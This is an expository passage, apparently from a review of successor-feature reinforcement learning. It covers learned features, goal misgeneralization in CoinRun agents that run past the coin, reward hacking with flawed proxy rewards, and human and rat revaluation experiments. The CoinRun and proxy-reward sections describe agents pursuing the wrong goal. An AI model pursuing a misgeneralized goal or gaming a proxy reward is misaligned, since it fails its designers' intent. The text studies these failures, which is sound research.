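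Chua and colleagues say that the reward weights w do not follow the drift and that the basic features and successor features do most of the adapting. The training settings partly impose this apparently clean separation of objective and knowledge. For three of the four bodies, the learning rate of w was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, so w could hardly change in two million steps. The network also learned the basic features during training, and even a constant w can come to represent a different reward when the features it multiplies change.

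## Learned features and goals that training never separates

The grid experiments gave the agents hand-specified basic features. An agent that sees only camera images has to learn φ, usually in the same network that learns the forecast ψ and the reward weights w. This makes a value error harder to attribute to ψ or w, because many different pairs of the two give the same values and a single entry in either has no fixed meaning. If two things always occurred together in training, the network may also have formed one feature for both.

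### Mixing counts and weights

In the household robot's hall, the true counts for the laundry room and the dock were ψ = (0.2, 0.8) and the true weights were w = (0, 10), which gave a value of 8. Suppose a network learns two different features from the same runs. The first is the sum of the old features, which marks arrival in either room, and the second is the laundry feature minus the dock feature. The counts are now 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the weights that reproduce the rewards are (5, −5). The laundry room still earns 5 − 5 = 0 and the dock 5 + 5 = 10, so the value is still 1.0 × 5 + (−0.6) × (−5) = 8.

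Any invertible matrix A can mix the features in this way. If Aφ replaces φ, the successor features become Aψ, because an expected sum of mixtures is the same mixture of expected sums. The weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w then leave every value unchanged:

(Aψ) · ((Aᵀ)⁻¹w) = ψ · w.

In the simplest case, doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves their product unchanged. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach point out in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that forward-backward representations have a similar freedom, because applying the same rotation to both F and B does not change their product.

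The error still splits into an occupancy term and a reward term when the features change, provided that the truth and the estimate use the same φ. In the new features, the robot's wrong counts (0.6, 0.4) become (1.0, 0.2), and its wrong weights (10, 0) become (5, 5). The errors are (0, 0.8) in the counts and (0, 10) in the weights. The occupancy, reward and product terms are still −4, −6 and +8.

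The contributions of individual features do change. With the old features, the laundry room contributed +2 to the reward term and the dock −8. With the new ones, the contributions are 0 and −6, and neither belongs to a room. A count of −0.6 also cannot be a number of visits.

Comparing agents that use different features can make errors appear where there are none. Suppose two robots are both faultless, but one stores successor features (0.2, 0.8) and reward weights (0, 10), while the other stores (1.0, −0.6) and (5, −5). An observer who treats the first as correct and subtracts entry by entry finds an occupancy term of −14, a reward term of −11 and a product term of +25. The terms sum to zero, as they should, but each is an artefact of the difference in features.

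In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments*, Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues (2016) describe a way to translate one set of features into another. Their robot learned to navigate one maze after another, and its features changed with each new task. For every old task, the network also learned a matrix that turned the new features back into the old ones. The same matrix converts the successor features, because these are expected sums of the features and taking an expected sum is linear. Zhang and colleagues used the matrix to preserve old solutions, but an observer could use one to express two agents' forecasts in the same features before subtracting them. The method assumes that the two sets of features are linearly related.

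Some training methods scale every feature vector to length 1 or push the features towards being uncorrelated and equally large. These methods rule out stretching the features but not rotating them. Replacing the robot's features with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, would leave the length of every feature vector unchanged.

### Predicting rewards and rebuilding images

An early method for learning φ from images comes from Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted features that predict the immediate reward and also distinguish states from one another. Their network has four parts:

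1. A feature branch turns the image s into φ(s).
2. A linear layer with weights w predicts the reward as φ(s) · w.
3. A decoder g tries to rebuild the image from φ(s).
4. A successor branch takes φ(s) and an action and returns ψ.

The squared errors of the reward prediction and of the rebuilt image together train φ:

(r − φ(s) · w)² + ‖s − g(φ(s))‖².

Kulkarni and colleagues alternate this with training the successor branch on the forecasting error, which they prevent from changing φ. Because most steps in their maze give no informative reward, they draw a fifth of the samples for reward training from a separate store of samples with non-zero rewards.

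The agent performed about as well as a deep Q-network, a standard model-free method, in a grid maze and in a three-dimensional map of four rooms. When the experimenters raised the reward at the maze's goal from 1 to 3 and updated only the reward weights w, the predicted value at the start, far from the goal, soon reached its new level.

This is reward revaluation under favourable conditions. The goal stayed in place, so the old ψ still described a suitable route, and φ already represented the goal because reaching it was rewarded in training. The test does not show whether φ would represent an object that had never affected the reward. Zhang and colleagues likewise call the change of scale a special case.

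### Features that collapse

Kulkarni and colleagues had good reason to keep the forecasting error from training φ. The error is φ(s) + γψ(s′) − ψ(s), and a network can reduce it to zero by giving every state the same features, which researchers call collapse. For example, with φ = 1 everywhere and γ = 0.9, the forecast ψ = 10 is exact in every state of an endless task, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0.

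If an agent's learned features have collapsed to a single constant, splitting its value error into an occupancy term and a reward term would mislead an observer. The agent predicts that feature perfectly wherever it goes, so the occupancy term is zero even if it has learned nothing about the building. It also predicts the same reward in every state, so the whole error appears in the reward term.

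*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) prevents collapse without a decoder. The basic features are the encoder's output for the next state, scaled to length 1, and the update treats them as fixed targets. The weights w learn only from a separate reward-prediction error. The rest of the network learns by predicting values computed with w, so the training reward still influences which features the network learns.

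Collapse can also be partial. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) trains an encoder to predict the features of later states. The features grew more alike during training without becoming constant. An added penalty pushes them apart.

### Features learned without rewards

Many recent methods train φ before any reward is available. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) lists four: predicting the next state, approximating the successor measure with a small number of features, predicting the next state's features, and predicting the features of states further ahead.

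*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) learns the features and the forecast together from recorded transitions that contain no rewards. A state encoder produces the input to the forecast, and a task encoder's output serves as the basic features φ. For each policy label z, a predictor learns the successor features ψ of the task encoder's output by the usual temporal-difference rule. A second predictor does the same with the encoders swapped, which trains the task encoder. Each policy chooses actions with a high ψ · z. When rewards arrive, linear regression on the task features gives w.

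Bagatella and colleagues prove that features do not collapse in an idealized version of the algorithm, in which the predictors are linear and reach their best values before each small change to the encoders. The overlaps between features then stay constant, so features that start out distinct remain distinct. The practical algorithm doesn't meet these conditions exactly and includes a penalty for correlated features. Other theorems, which connect the training objective to the successor measure, assume that a step from s to s′ is as likely as the reverse step. This assumption fails if, for example, the household robot can fall down a staircase but not climb it.

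The researchers compared TD-JEPA with seven other ways of learning representations, using the same network architecture for each. On four simulated bodies, average returns out of a maximum of 1,000 ranged from 293 to 629 when the agents saw camera images, but only from 591 to 661 when they received positions and speeds directly. TD-JEPA had the highest average in both cases. The larger spread with images suggests that much of an agent's failure can come from the representation when it sees images.

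The two encoders also separate two kinds of fault. The agent cannot assign a reward to an object that the task encoder omits, and if the state encoder omits the object, the forecast cannot depend on where it is. In Kulkarni and colleagues' network, one φ serves both purposes, so a missing object could cause both faults at once. Bagatella and colleagues found that separate encoders did better than a shared one more often than not, although the shared version also did well.

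### What the training reward preserves

The method used to train φ determines how much information about the world φ retains. Di Ventura and colleagues note that if φ is trained only to predict reward, one feature is enough, namely the reward itself, with w = 1. The successor feature ψ is then the value, and the agent's objective is entirely inside φ. An observer cannot learn the objective from w, because w is 1 whatever the agent was trained to seek. Refitting w can rescale the old objective or reverse its sign, but cannot replace it with a different one.

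Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, train φ to predict both the reward and a safety cost, and to reconstruct the state and action. The designer sets the relative importance of the three errors. They report that when the cost areas move, the agent can adapt within a few interactions by refitting the cost weights. But they freeze φ after a set number of steps, so it must already contain whatever the new cost depends on.

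Training features to reconstruct the image preserves more than just information about the reward, but it favours objects that fill a large part of the image. A coin of 5 by 5 pixels covers only 0.6 per cent of a 64 by 64 pixel image, so a decoder that leaves the coin out makes only a small error.

Training without rewards removes the direct influence of one objective but doesn't guarantee that φ includes a feature for the coin. If the coin always lies beside the exit, that feature adds nothing to a forecast that already includes the exit. More training levels of the same kind would not change this.

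### One representation for every reward

Touati and Ollivier guarantee the best policy for every reward only if F and B match the successor measure exactly. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach prove that an exact match needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. A robot with continuous positions has infinitely many of these combinations, so its representation is always an approximation, however large the network is.

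With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted optimal value can be arbitrarily large, depending on the reward. For example, the agent always predicts a value of zero for a reward uncorrelated with B, so multiplying that reward by 1,000 multiplies the error by 1,000. Better forecasts with the same features would not reduce this error.

The critique also concerns how the pair learns. F must describe the policy, but the policy comes from F, so each change in one changes the target for the other. The usual proof that value learning converges does not cover this loop. Zheng and colleagues tested it in a three-state world where one action keeps the agent at the start and the other two lead to states it never leaves. After 100,000 training steps, the predicted successor measure still had an error of about 0.04. Their variant, which describes only the policy that collected the data, brought its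 errors below 10⁻⁷ within 40,000 steps. The two methods learn different quantities, so this comparison shows how reliably each learns its own target, not which contains more information about the best policies.

Zheng and colleagues leave open whether the original method converges. But an inaccurate value in such an agent could have at least three causes unrelated to a false belief about the building: too few dimensions, a policy and forecast that have not converged, and approximation error in the network.

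### The coin at the end of the level

One experiment shows how an agent can behave when training never separates two possible goals. It uses CoinRun, a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left and must avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin, the only source of reward, at the far right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on many generated levels in which a coin was always against the wall at the right end. Collecting the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the level. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin placed at random somewhere accessible. The agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps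 its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

The share of coins collected is a poor measure of what an agent pursues, because an agent that ignores the coin may still run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels in the same way and found that it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and when it missed the coin it kept moving to the right, so the small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

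Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. These results show that training can separate the two goals. They don't show which part of the agent had confused them, because the varied levels provide new information about rewards, features and future events at once.

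Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the agent that predicts values. They fed it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. It predicted much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In another test, the agent could pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The part of the agent that chose actions had therefore learned a different goal from the critic.

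This mismatch limits how much any split of the critic's error could explain about the agent's behaviour. An agent that chooses actions directly from ψ · w does not have this mismatch, because the values determine its choices.

### Three agents that run to the exit

Suppose three agents with successor features are trained on such levels and then tested on levels where the coin has moved. All three run to the end. In every ten runs, each agent on average hits the coin once by chance, which ends the level, reaches the exit eight times, and dies once. With features for the coin and the exit, the true counts are (0.1, 0.8). The correct weights are (10, 0), so the true value without discounting is 1. These agents and numbers are invented for illustration.

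The exit-valuing agent forecasts the counts correctly but has the weights (5, 5). In training, the coin and the exit always appeared together, so these weights predicted the correct reward of 10. Gradient descent starting from zero weights would produce them, because both features receive the same correction at every step. The agent now predicts 0.1 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.5, and the error of 3.5 is all in the reward term.

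The one-detector agent has a single feature, which equals 1 when the agent touches a coin, reaches an exit or does both at once. The feature's weight is 10, which was also correct in training. The agent correctly forecasts a count of 0.9 and predicts 9, so the error is 8. In the exact split, this error is again a reward term, but it comes from φ, which merges two events with different rewards.

The outdated-forecast agent has both features and the correct weights (10, 0). It predicts 8 because it believes the coin is still beside the exit and expects to collect it on eight runs in ten. Its error of 7 is all in the occupancy term, (0.8 − 0.1) × 10.

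| Agent | Predicted value | Occupancy term | Reward term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit-valuing | 4.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| One-detector | 9 | 0 | 8, through φ |
| Outdated-forecast | 8 | 7 | 0 |

None of the agents has a reason to detour for the coin. The exit-valuing and one-detector agents would gain as much from the exit, and the outdated-forecast agent expects the coin to be at the exit.

The definition of goal misgeneralization does not distinguish the three runners either. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization when the agent's reward is low but its path is more probable for a goal-seeking agent than for an unoptimized policy. In a grid world, their test gave a probability above 0.999 that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-seeking agent, compared with 0.07 for the path of a policy that got stuck. All three runners would presumably meet this definition,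 even though the outdated-forecast agent has the correct objective and a false belief about where the coin is.

The same ambiguity arises in another of their experiments. An agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It may have assigned reward to the keys themselves, which would be an error in w. Or it may have predicted that every key would lead to an opened chest, as in training, which would be an error in ψ.

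### Measurements that tell the agents apart

Measuring the two terms identifies the agent with the outdated forecast. It predicted that its coin feature would occur 0.8 times per run, but over many runs the feature occurs 0.1 times per run on average. The other two agents forecast their features correctly.

A simpler test is to show each agent a coin away from the exit, then an exit without a coin, and record the predicted reward φ · ŵ for each single step, which doesn't depend on any forecast. The observer can then refit the weights to the rewards in the new levels, holding φ fixed, to distinguish a wrong weight from a merged feature.

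| Agent | Reward predicted for the coin | Reward predicted for the exit | Weights after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit-valuing | 5 | 5 | (10, 0) |
| One-detector | 10 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Outdated-forecast | 10 | 0 | (10, 0) |

Refitting gives the exit-valuing agent the correct objective, though it may still need a new forecast for a route to the coin. For the one-detector agent, least squares gives a reward weight of 0.1 × 10 / 0.9, or about 1.1. Its predicted value becomes 0.9 times that weight, or 1, and its value error disappears. But the agent still assigns the same reward to the coin and the exit, so it has no more reason than before to look for the coin. The observer has to check the reward errors one by one. The refitted reward prediction is about 8.9 too low at the coin and 1.1 too high at the exit.

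All these measurements remain valid if the learned features are mixtures, because predicted rewards and the errors left after refitting do not depend on which coordinates the network uses. Someone looking for a "coin entry" in w might not find one, even in the outdated-forecast agent.

The critic test of Langosco and colleagues is less informative because it measures only the product of forecast and weights. It does provide evidence against the agent having both weights of (5, 5) and a correct forecast. Such an agent would predict 10 at the end of a level if the coin was there and 5 if it was not, but the critic showed no such difference. That result is consistent with a merged detector, an outdated forecast or weights of (0, 10), which put the whole reward on the exit.

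Their results cannot locate the error more precisely, because the agents learned by proximal policy optimization, which stores neither ψ nor w. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that ordinary Q-networks need not clearly separate knowledge of the policy's consequences from knowledge of the rewards. An experimenter would have to train an agent with successor features on the same CoinRun levels and check that it also runs past the coin before attributing the error to ψ or w.

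*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses reward features to address a related failure, in which the training reward is a flawed proxy for what the designers want. The method trains a policy against the worst true reward that still correlates with the proxy to a given degree. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this worst case is a list of weights that a person can read. The method helps find which features a policy is vulnerable to, but someone must name the features first. In CoinRun, the training reward was correct, and a network that learns from pixels may have no separate coin feature to assign a weight to.

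## People retrained on changed rewards or changed transitions

An observer can read the expected counts and reward weights stored in an artificial agent, but psychologists cannot read them in people, so they rely on revaluation tests. Someone who uses stored successor predictions should adapt to changed rewards but not to changed transitions. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues looked for this difference in two experiments in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017).

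### Two sequences of pictures

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 69 people and analysed the data of 58. They excluded four who did not learn the task in time and seven who often failed a simple attention check. Each participant played 20 games, eight with changed rewards, eight with changed transitions and four control games with no change. Every game had three phases:

1. **Learning.** Participants watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. They could not influence the sequences, but they sorted every picture as a face, a scene or an object, which served as the attention check. They then rated which of the two starting pictures led to more reward.
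2. **Relearning.** The sequences now began at the middle pictures. The experimenters swapped either the rewards of the two final pictures or the connections, so that each middle picture led to the other sequence's final picture.
3. **Test.** Participants rated the starting pictures again and had 20 seconds to answer.

Participants never saw the starting pictures during relearning. The revaluation score is how far a participant's rating moved towards the starting picture that had become better.

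Scores were higher after reward revaluation than after transition revaluation (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). Both were far higher than in the control games, with t values of 10.14 and 9.05. The control scores did not differ significantly from zero. People therefore adapted to both changes, and the difference between the two revaluation conditions was small compared with the adaptation.

Momennejad and colleagues took this small difference as a sign that people store successor predictions. A model-free learner fails both tests and a model-based learner passes both, so a mixture of the two would adapt partially and equally to both changes. Adding some successor representation (SR) to planning produces the observed pattern.

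The researchers fitted a model-based learner, an SR learner and a hybrid of the two to the average scores, and only the hybrid matched them. But the fit adds little to the evidence, because the hybrid can match any result in which people adapt partially to new transitions. Suppose that the final pictures give rewards of 10 and 1 and that ratings are proportional to predicted value. The values of the two starting pictures differ by 9 before either change and should differ by −9 after it. The model-based learner's preference moves by 18 in both conditions, while the SR learner's moves by 18 after reward revaluation and 0 after transition revaluation. If the hybrid gives the model-based learner weight w, its preference moves by 18 after reward revaluation and 18w after transition revaluation. The fitted w is therefore the average transition revaluation score divided by the average reward revaluation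 score.

### A planner that learns rewards faster

The fitted models also assume that participants had fully learned the change by the end of relearning. If they had not, a learner with no stored successor predictions could produce the same asymmetry just by learning rewards faster than transitions.

With a learning rate α, a learner that meets a change n times moves a fraction 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ of the way to the new fact. Musial and colleagues simulated a model-based learner with rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. After three encounters, such a learner has covered 99.9 per cent of the distance for a reward but only 65.7 per cent for a transition. In the example with rewards of 10 and 1, its preference between the starting pictures moves as follows:

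| Change | Preference before | Preference after | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards swapped | 9 | −8.98 | 17.98 |
| Connections swapped | 9 | −2.83 | 11.83 |

A hybrid model that weights planning at about two thirds makes the same predictions, so the average scores cannot show whether a person relies partly on outdated visit counts or plans with half-learned transitions.

People may also learn changed rewards and changed transitions at different rates. A new reward changes one fact about one picture, while a swapped connection changes an association between two pictures that participants have seen together many times. Someone who has learned that a corridor leads to the dock might reasonably treat one trip that ends elsewhere as an accident.

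The first experiment contains some evidence against this account. During relearning, the experimenters asked participants after every five pictures which middle picture they preferred, and the phase ended after three correct answers or 20 pictures. Participants did not reach three correct answers sooner when the rewards had changed. But the questions measured only preference, and the simulated planner prefers the right middle picture after one encounter with a new reward and after two with a new connection. Such a small delay could easily go unnoticed.

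### Rooms in a castle

Policy revaluation is a better check because it changes a reward but no transitions. A planner that learns rewards quickly should pass it as easily as it passes reward revaluation, while an ordinary SR learner should fail.

Momennejad and colleagues included this condition in their second experiment, an online game in which participants moved through a castle to collect rewards. From the first room, they could enter either of two middle rooms, each with two open doors to final rooms. In transition revaluation, the experimenters changed which doors were open. In policy revaluation, they put a large new reward in a final room, which changed the best door in one of the middle rooms and therefore the best first move.

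The experimenters recruited 115 people and excluded 27 who failed to learn the best choices in at least one game, leaving 88. Each game had 39 learning trials, followed by nine relearning trials that never began in the first room. Participants then made a single choice from the first room, and the experimenters recorded whether they had switched.

The reported regression coefficients imply that the odds of switching were 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation, and 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. The odds after policy and transition revaluation did not differ significantly (p = 0.58). In all three conditions, people switched much more often than in the control game, so they were again partly successful even where an SR learner should fail.

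These results count against a planner whose only fault is slow learning of transitions, but they do not rule out every planner. A planner that assumes it will take its old door in the middle room would not consider the new reward when choosing in the first room. One of Russek and colleagues' agents, which recomputed its expected visits before each choice, worked roughly this way. If such an agent also learned transitions slowly, it would do worse on both tests, as people did.

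The comparison between policy and transition revaluation is also imprecise, since each participant made one test choice per condition. The experiment did not detect a difference (p = 0.58), but a moderate one could still exist.

### A ten-state task with 520 drinkers

Musial and colleagues extended the castle task to ten states to test whether people with risky drinking habits rely more on successor predictions. They recruited participants online and grouped them by their scores on a standard alcohol-use questionnaire. The final sample had 260 high-risk and 260 low-risk drinkers. Half of each group searched the rooms of an apartment for hidden cash, and the other half searched the rooms of a bar for their favourite drink.

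The states formed five stages. Participants chose between two doors at the first stage and again at the second, which gave four paths, and each later state offered only one action. Rewards came at the fourth stage and ranged from nothing to 45 euros or three glasses.

Each condition began with 24 trials from the first room, of which the first four were forced choices that took participants down every path once. Nine relearning trials followed, three from each of the third-stage rooms. Participants then made five test choices from the first room, without seeing the result. There were five conditions:

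- In **reward revaluation**, a large reward replaced a small one.
- In **goal-state revaluation**, a large reward appeared in an empty room on the way to a small one.
- In **transition revaluation**, the connections between the third and fourth stages changed.
- In **policy revaluation**, a large reward appeared in an empty room that was on no path to any earlier reward.
- In the **control** condition, a new reward appeared, but the best path stayed the same.

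The researchers counted a test choice as successful only if the participant picked the entire new best path. In the control condition, they counted how many times participants mistakenly left the old best path, which measures forgetting and random behaviour.

The researchers first analysed the 130 low-risk drinkers who searched the apartment:

| Condition | Odds ratio against transition revaluation | Odds ratio against mistaken switches in the control |
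|---|---|---|
| Reward revaluation | 1,192 | 1,548 |
| Goal-state revaluation | 713 | 927 |
| Policy revaluation | 765 | 994 |
| Transition revaluation | – | 1.3 |

The figures are large because they compare odds rather than percentages. A rise from 3 to 97 per cent, for example, gives an odds ratio of 1,045. The regression also allows for differences between individuals, so its ratios describe a typical participant and can be larger than ratios calculated from the group's pooled choices.

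The asymmetry between rewards and transitions was much stronger than in the castle. Participants adapted to new transitions no more often than they switched by mistake in the control condition (p = 0.855). Also unlike in the castle, participants did about as well on policy revaluation as on reward revaluation (p = 0.19), although Musial and colleagues had predicted they would do worse.

Across all 520 participants, the odds ratios relative to transition revaluation were 25 for reward revaluation, 24 for goal-state revaluation and 20 for policy revaluation. In this larger sample, people did succeed after transition changes more often than they switched by mistake, with an odds ratio of 16.

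An ordinary SR learner does not explain this result. Simulated SR agents, with 25 combinations of learning rate and discount factor, showed their expected pattern only under strong discounting. Many also failed to learn the best path initially, whereas no more than about 6 per cent of participants failed in any condition. No combination produced both the good initial learning and the success in policy revaluation.

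One possible explanation was that participants had explored enough during learning that even an ordinary SR would contain visits to the room that later held the new reward. But in the policy condition, they had chosen the worst path in only about 1 per cent of learning trials. Participants who chose it more often did not show a larger advantage of policy over transition revaluation.

### Expected visits under random choices

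Musial and colleagues think their participants probably used something close to a random-policy SR, which stores the expected state visits of an agent that chooses every available action equally often.

The corridor that leads to a fork between rooms A and B shows why storing a random-policy forecast helps in policy revaluation. In the corridor, an agent trained to visit A has a forecast of (0.81, 0), while a random-policy forecast would be (0.405, 0.405). When a reward of 10 moves to B, an agent using the random-policy forecast predicts 4.05 from walking on and 0.9 from the side door. It underestimates the best achievable value of 8.1, but it correctly walks on and can pick B at the fork.

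The random-policy forecast still fails when the transitions change. If both turns at the fork now lead to A and the agent learns this only at the fork, the forecast in the corridor stays at (0.405, 0.405). The agent still predicts 4.05 from walking on and walks past the side door, even though it can no longer reach the reward in B.

Averaging over all choices can lead the agent to choose badly even if nothing changes. Suppose A gives a reward of 10 and B gives a reward of -10. Under the random-policy forecast, walking on has a value of 0, so the agent takes the side door for 0.9. It could have received 8.1 by walking on and turning to A.

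In the simulations, the agent learned one-step transitions during the four forced trials, converted them into a matrix of expected visits under random choices, and kept that matrix fixed until relearning began. Over a range of settings, it passed reward, goal-state and policy revaluation but failed transition revaluation. A reduced version, which kept counts only for the three fourth-stage states and the final state, showed the same pattern.

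The forced trials make a random-policy SR more plausible in this task, because participants began by visiting all four paths equally often. But one visit to each path is not enough for the standard temporal-difference rule to learn the SR, since the rule carries information back only one state per run. Musial and colleagues suggest that people may plan with single steps at first and later store the result in a form that takes less computation to use. Alternatively, people may use a learning rule that updates every earlier state on a path at once.

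### Two explanations with almost the same fit

The planner with unequal learning rates also passes reward, goal-state and policy revaluation and does worse on transition revaluation. The condition that counted against this planner in the castle is now consistent with it. Musial and colleagues state that they cannot clearly distinguish the planner from a random-policy SR with their data, and they proposed the random-policy models only after seeing the results.

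They compared the two by fitting them to each person's choices. They measured fit with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which rewards a model for predicting the choices and penalizes it for each free parameter. Lower values are better. The best models also included some model-free learning:

| Model, combined with model-free learning | Free parameters | Average BIC, all participants |
|---|---|---|
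| Reduced random-policy SR | 3 | 125.8 |
| Planner with separate learning rates | 4 | 130.9 |

The difference of 5.1 comes entirely from the penalty. Each person made 250 choices in the calculation, so an extra parameter adds a penalty of ln 250, or about 5.5. Without the penalty, the planner predicts the choices very slightly better. Preferring the simpler SR model is reasonable, but it is simpler partly because of how the researchers set it up. It uses one learning rate for both its visit counts and its reward weights, fixes the time at which the matrix stops changing, and assumes which states to keep.

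When Musial and colleagues used the fitted parameters to simulate new choices, the SR models did better, coming closer to the large gap between transition revaluation and the other conditions. The researchers also had trouble recovering the combined planner's two learning rates from simulated data. The correlations between the original and recovered values were 0.57 for rewards and 0.66 for transitions, so the estimates of these rates, which define the combined-planner account, are uncertain.

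Response times also provide evidence, but the two studies found opposite patterns. In the picture experiment, people responded more slowly after transition revaluation than after reward revaluation, and Momennejad and colleagues suggested that they had used slow planning where it was most needed. In the ten-state task, people responded faster after transition revaluation (552 milliseconds) than after reward revaluation (599 milliseconds). Musial and colleagues attribute this to an SR whose values had not changed, which left a clear difference between the options. Planning that barely took the new transitions into account would leave a similarly clear difference, so the faster responses are weak evidence against it.

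Longer relearning would separate the two accounts better. With a learning rate of 0.3, ten encounters with a new transition would bring the planner 97 per cent of the way to learning it, compared with 66 per cent after three. An SR learner that updates only from its own journeys would not improve at the start state, because relearning never begins there. Musial and colleagues propose longer relearning, along with tasks in which transitions and rewards are uncertain.

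### Planning, replay and setting

People's reliance on stored predictions seems to vary with the situation. Momennejad and colleagues had already found that people adapt to new transitions more than a pure SR can explain. According to Musial and colleagues, *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, by Kahn and Daw (2025), indicates that people plan more when an SR would give wrong values. Participants in that study could experience the errors of such predictions, whereas participants in the ten-state task received no feedback on their test choices. Planning through ten states also takes more effort than planning through six.

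The advantage of reward revaluation over transition revaluation also depended on the setting. Averaged over both groups of drinkers, the odds ratio was 73 in the apartment and 8.6 in the bar. High-risk and low-risk drinkers did not differ reliably in this advantage. In the fitted models, the drop in the bar comes from a larger share of model-free learning. Lower motivation in the bar is an unlikely cause, because participants had learned the best path equally well in both settings.

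People may also do some of their planning before the test begins. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 24 participants who played thieves looking for money in buildings. Participants first learned a two-stage task and then revisited only the second stage, where the rewards changed in half of the games. During rest periods, the researchers looked for brain activity that would indicate replay, the reactivation of earlier experiences.

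Participants who showed stronger evidence of replay during rest were more likely to adapt their first-stage choice afterwards. Participants whose brains responded more strongly to surprising rewards also showed more replay. In some games, the rewards varied randomly but their average stayed the same, which let the researchers distinguish surprise in general from surprise that required a new choice.

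The experiment shows a correlation and tested only changed rewards, but it still makes success in a revaluation test harder to interpret. Someone who passes may have planned when choosing or revised a stored prediction during the break. If replay can also revise expected visits, someone using an SR could pass a transition revaluation test after a long enough rest.

An SR that tracks uncertainty in its visit counts, including how their errors are correlated, could achieve something similar without replay. The household robot's count of visits to the dock from the hall depends on its count from the corridor, so when it corrects the corridor's count, it can also correct the hall's. This would fit the partial success in the castle, but Musial and colleagues consider it a poor match for the low-risk drinkers in the apartment, who hardly adapted to new transitions.

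Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, simulate the picture task with a learner that stores individual events with their context, which is a running blend of recent pictures and retrieved memories. It stores no visit counts or table of single steps. When shown a picture, it retrieves a weighted average of similar past events. They report that this mechanism accounts for human performance on the task, so the asymmetry does not by itself require stored successor predictions.

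### Where the change got lost

A failed revaluation test shows that a change did not affect the choice at the start. It does not show which stored quantity was wrong. In the two chains used earlier, state 1 leads through 3 to a reward of 10, and state 2 leads through 4 to a reward of 1. After the connections from 3 and 4 change places, states 1 and 3 are both worth 1. At least three learners could still predict 10 at state 1:

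| Learner | Predicted value of state 3 | Predicted value of state 1 | Outdated quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR learner | 1 | 10 | Expected visits from state 1 |
| Planner that missed the change | 10 | 10 | Next state after state 3 |
| Model-free learner | 1 | 10 | Stored value of state 1 |

All three have a value error of +9 at state 1. For the SR learner and the planner, the whole error is an occupancy term, because both have the correct rewards but still expect the old final state. The SR learner has learned the new connection but has not updated its predictions at state 1 to reflect it, while the planner's model of the connection is wrong. The model-free learner's error cannot be split into occupancy and reward terms, but a test with changed rewards would identify this learner, because it would fail that test too.

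Questions about the middle states can separate the SR learner from the planner. State 1 always leads to 3, and state 2 always leads to 4, so a consistent planner that prefers 4 to 3 must also prefer 2 to 1, whatever its learning rates are. An SR learner can prefer 4 to 3 and still prefer 1 to 2. The picture experiment recorded both preferences, but average revaluation scores cannot show how many people preferred 4 to 3 and also 1 to 2.

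The ten-state task is less informative on this point. Its third-stage rooms offered only one action, so participants' choices during relearning could not show whether they had noticed the new connections. In the test, a participant who missed the new connections would make the same choices as one who noticed them but relied on old expected visits. The experimenters could tell the two apart by asking participants, before the test, which room follows each third-stage room.

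## Rats in unrewarded mazes and with changed needs

Experimenters have to infer what a rat has learned from where it runs and which levers it presses, usually after changing something in its surroundings or its body. They may put food in a maze that the rat already knows, or keep the food the same and change the rat's need for it.

### Food on the eleventh day

The best-known maze study of this kind is *Introduction and removal of reward, and maze performance in rats*, which Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930. Hungry rats ran through a maze of 14 T-shaped units once a day, and each turn into a dead end counted as an error. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, another never did, and a third found it only from day 11 onwards.

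The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* reports that errors in the late-fed group dropped sharply on day 12, after a single meal in the maze. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, these rats did as well that day as the rats fed from the start. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the late-fed rats had learned the layout earlier but had no reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

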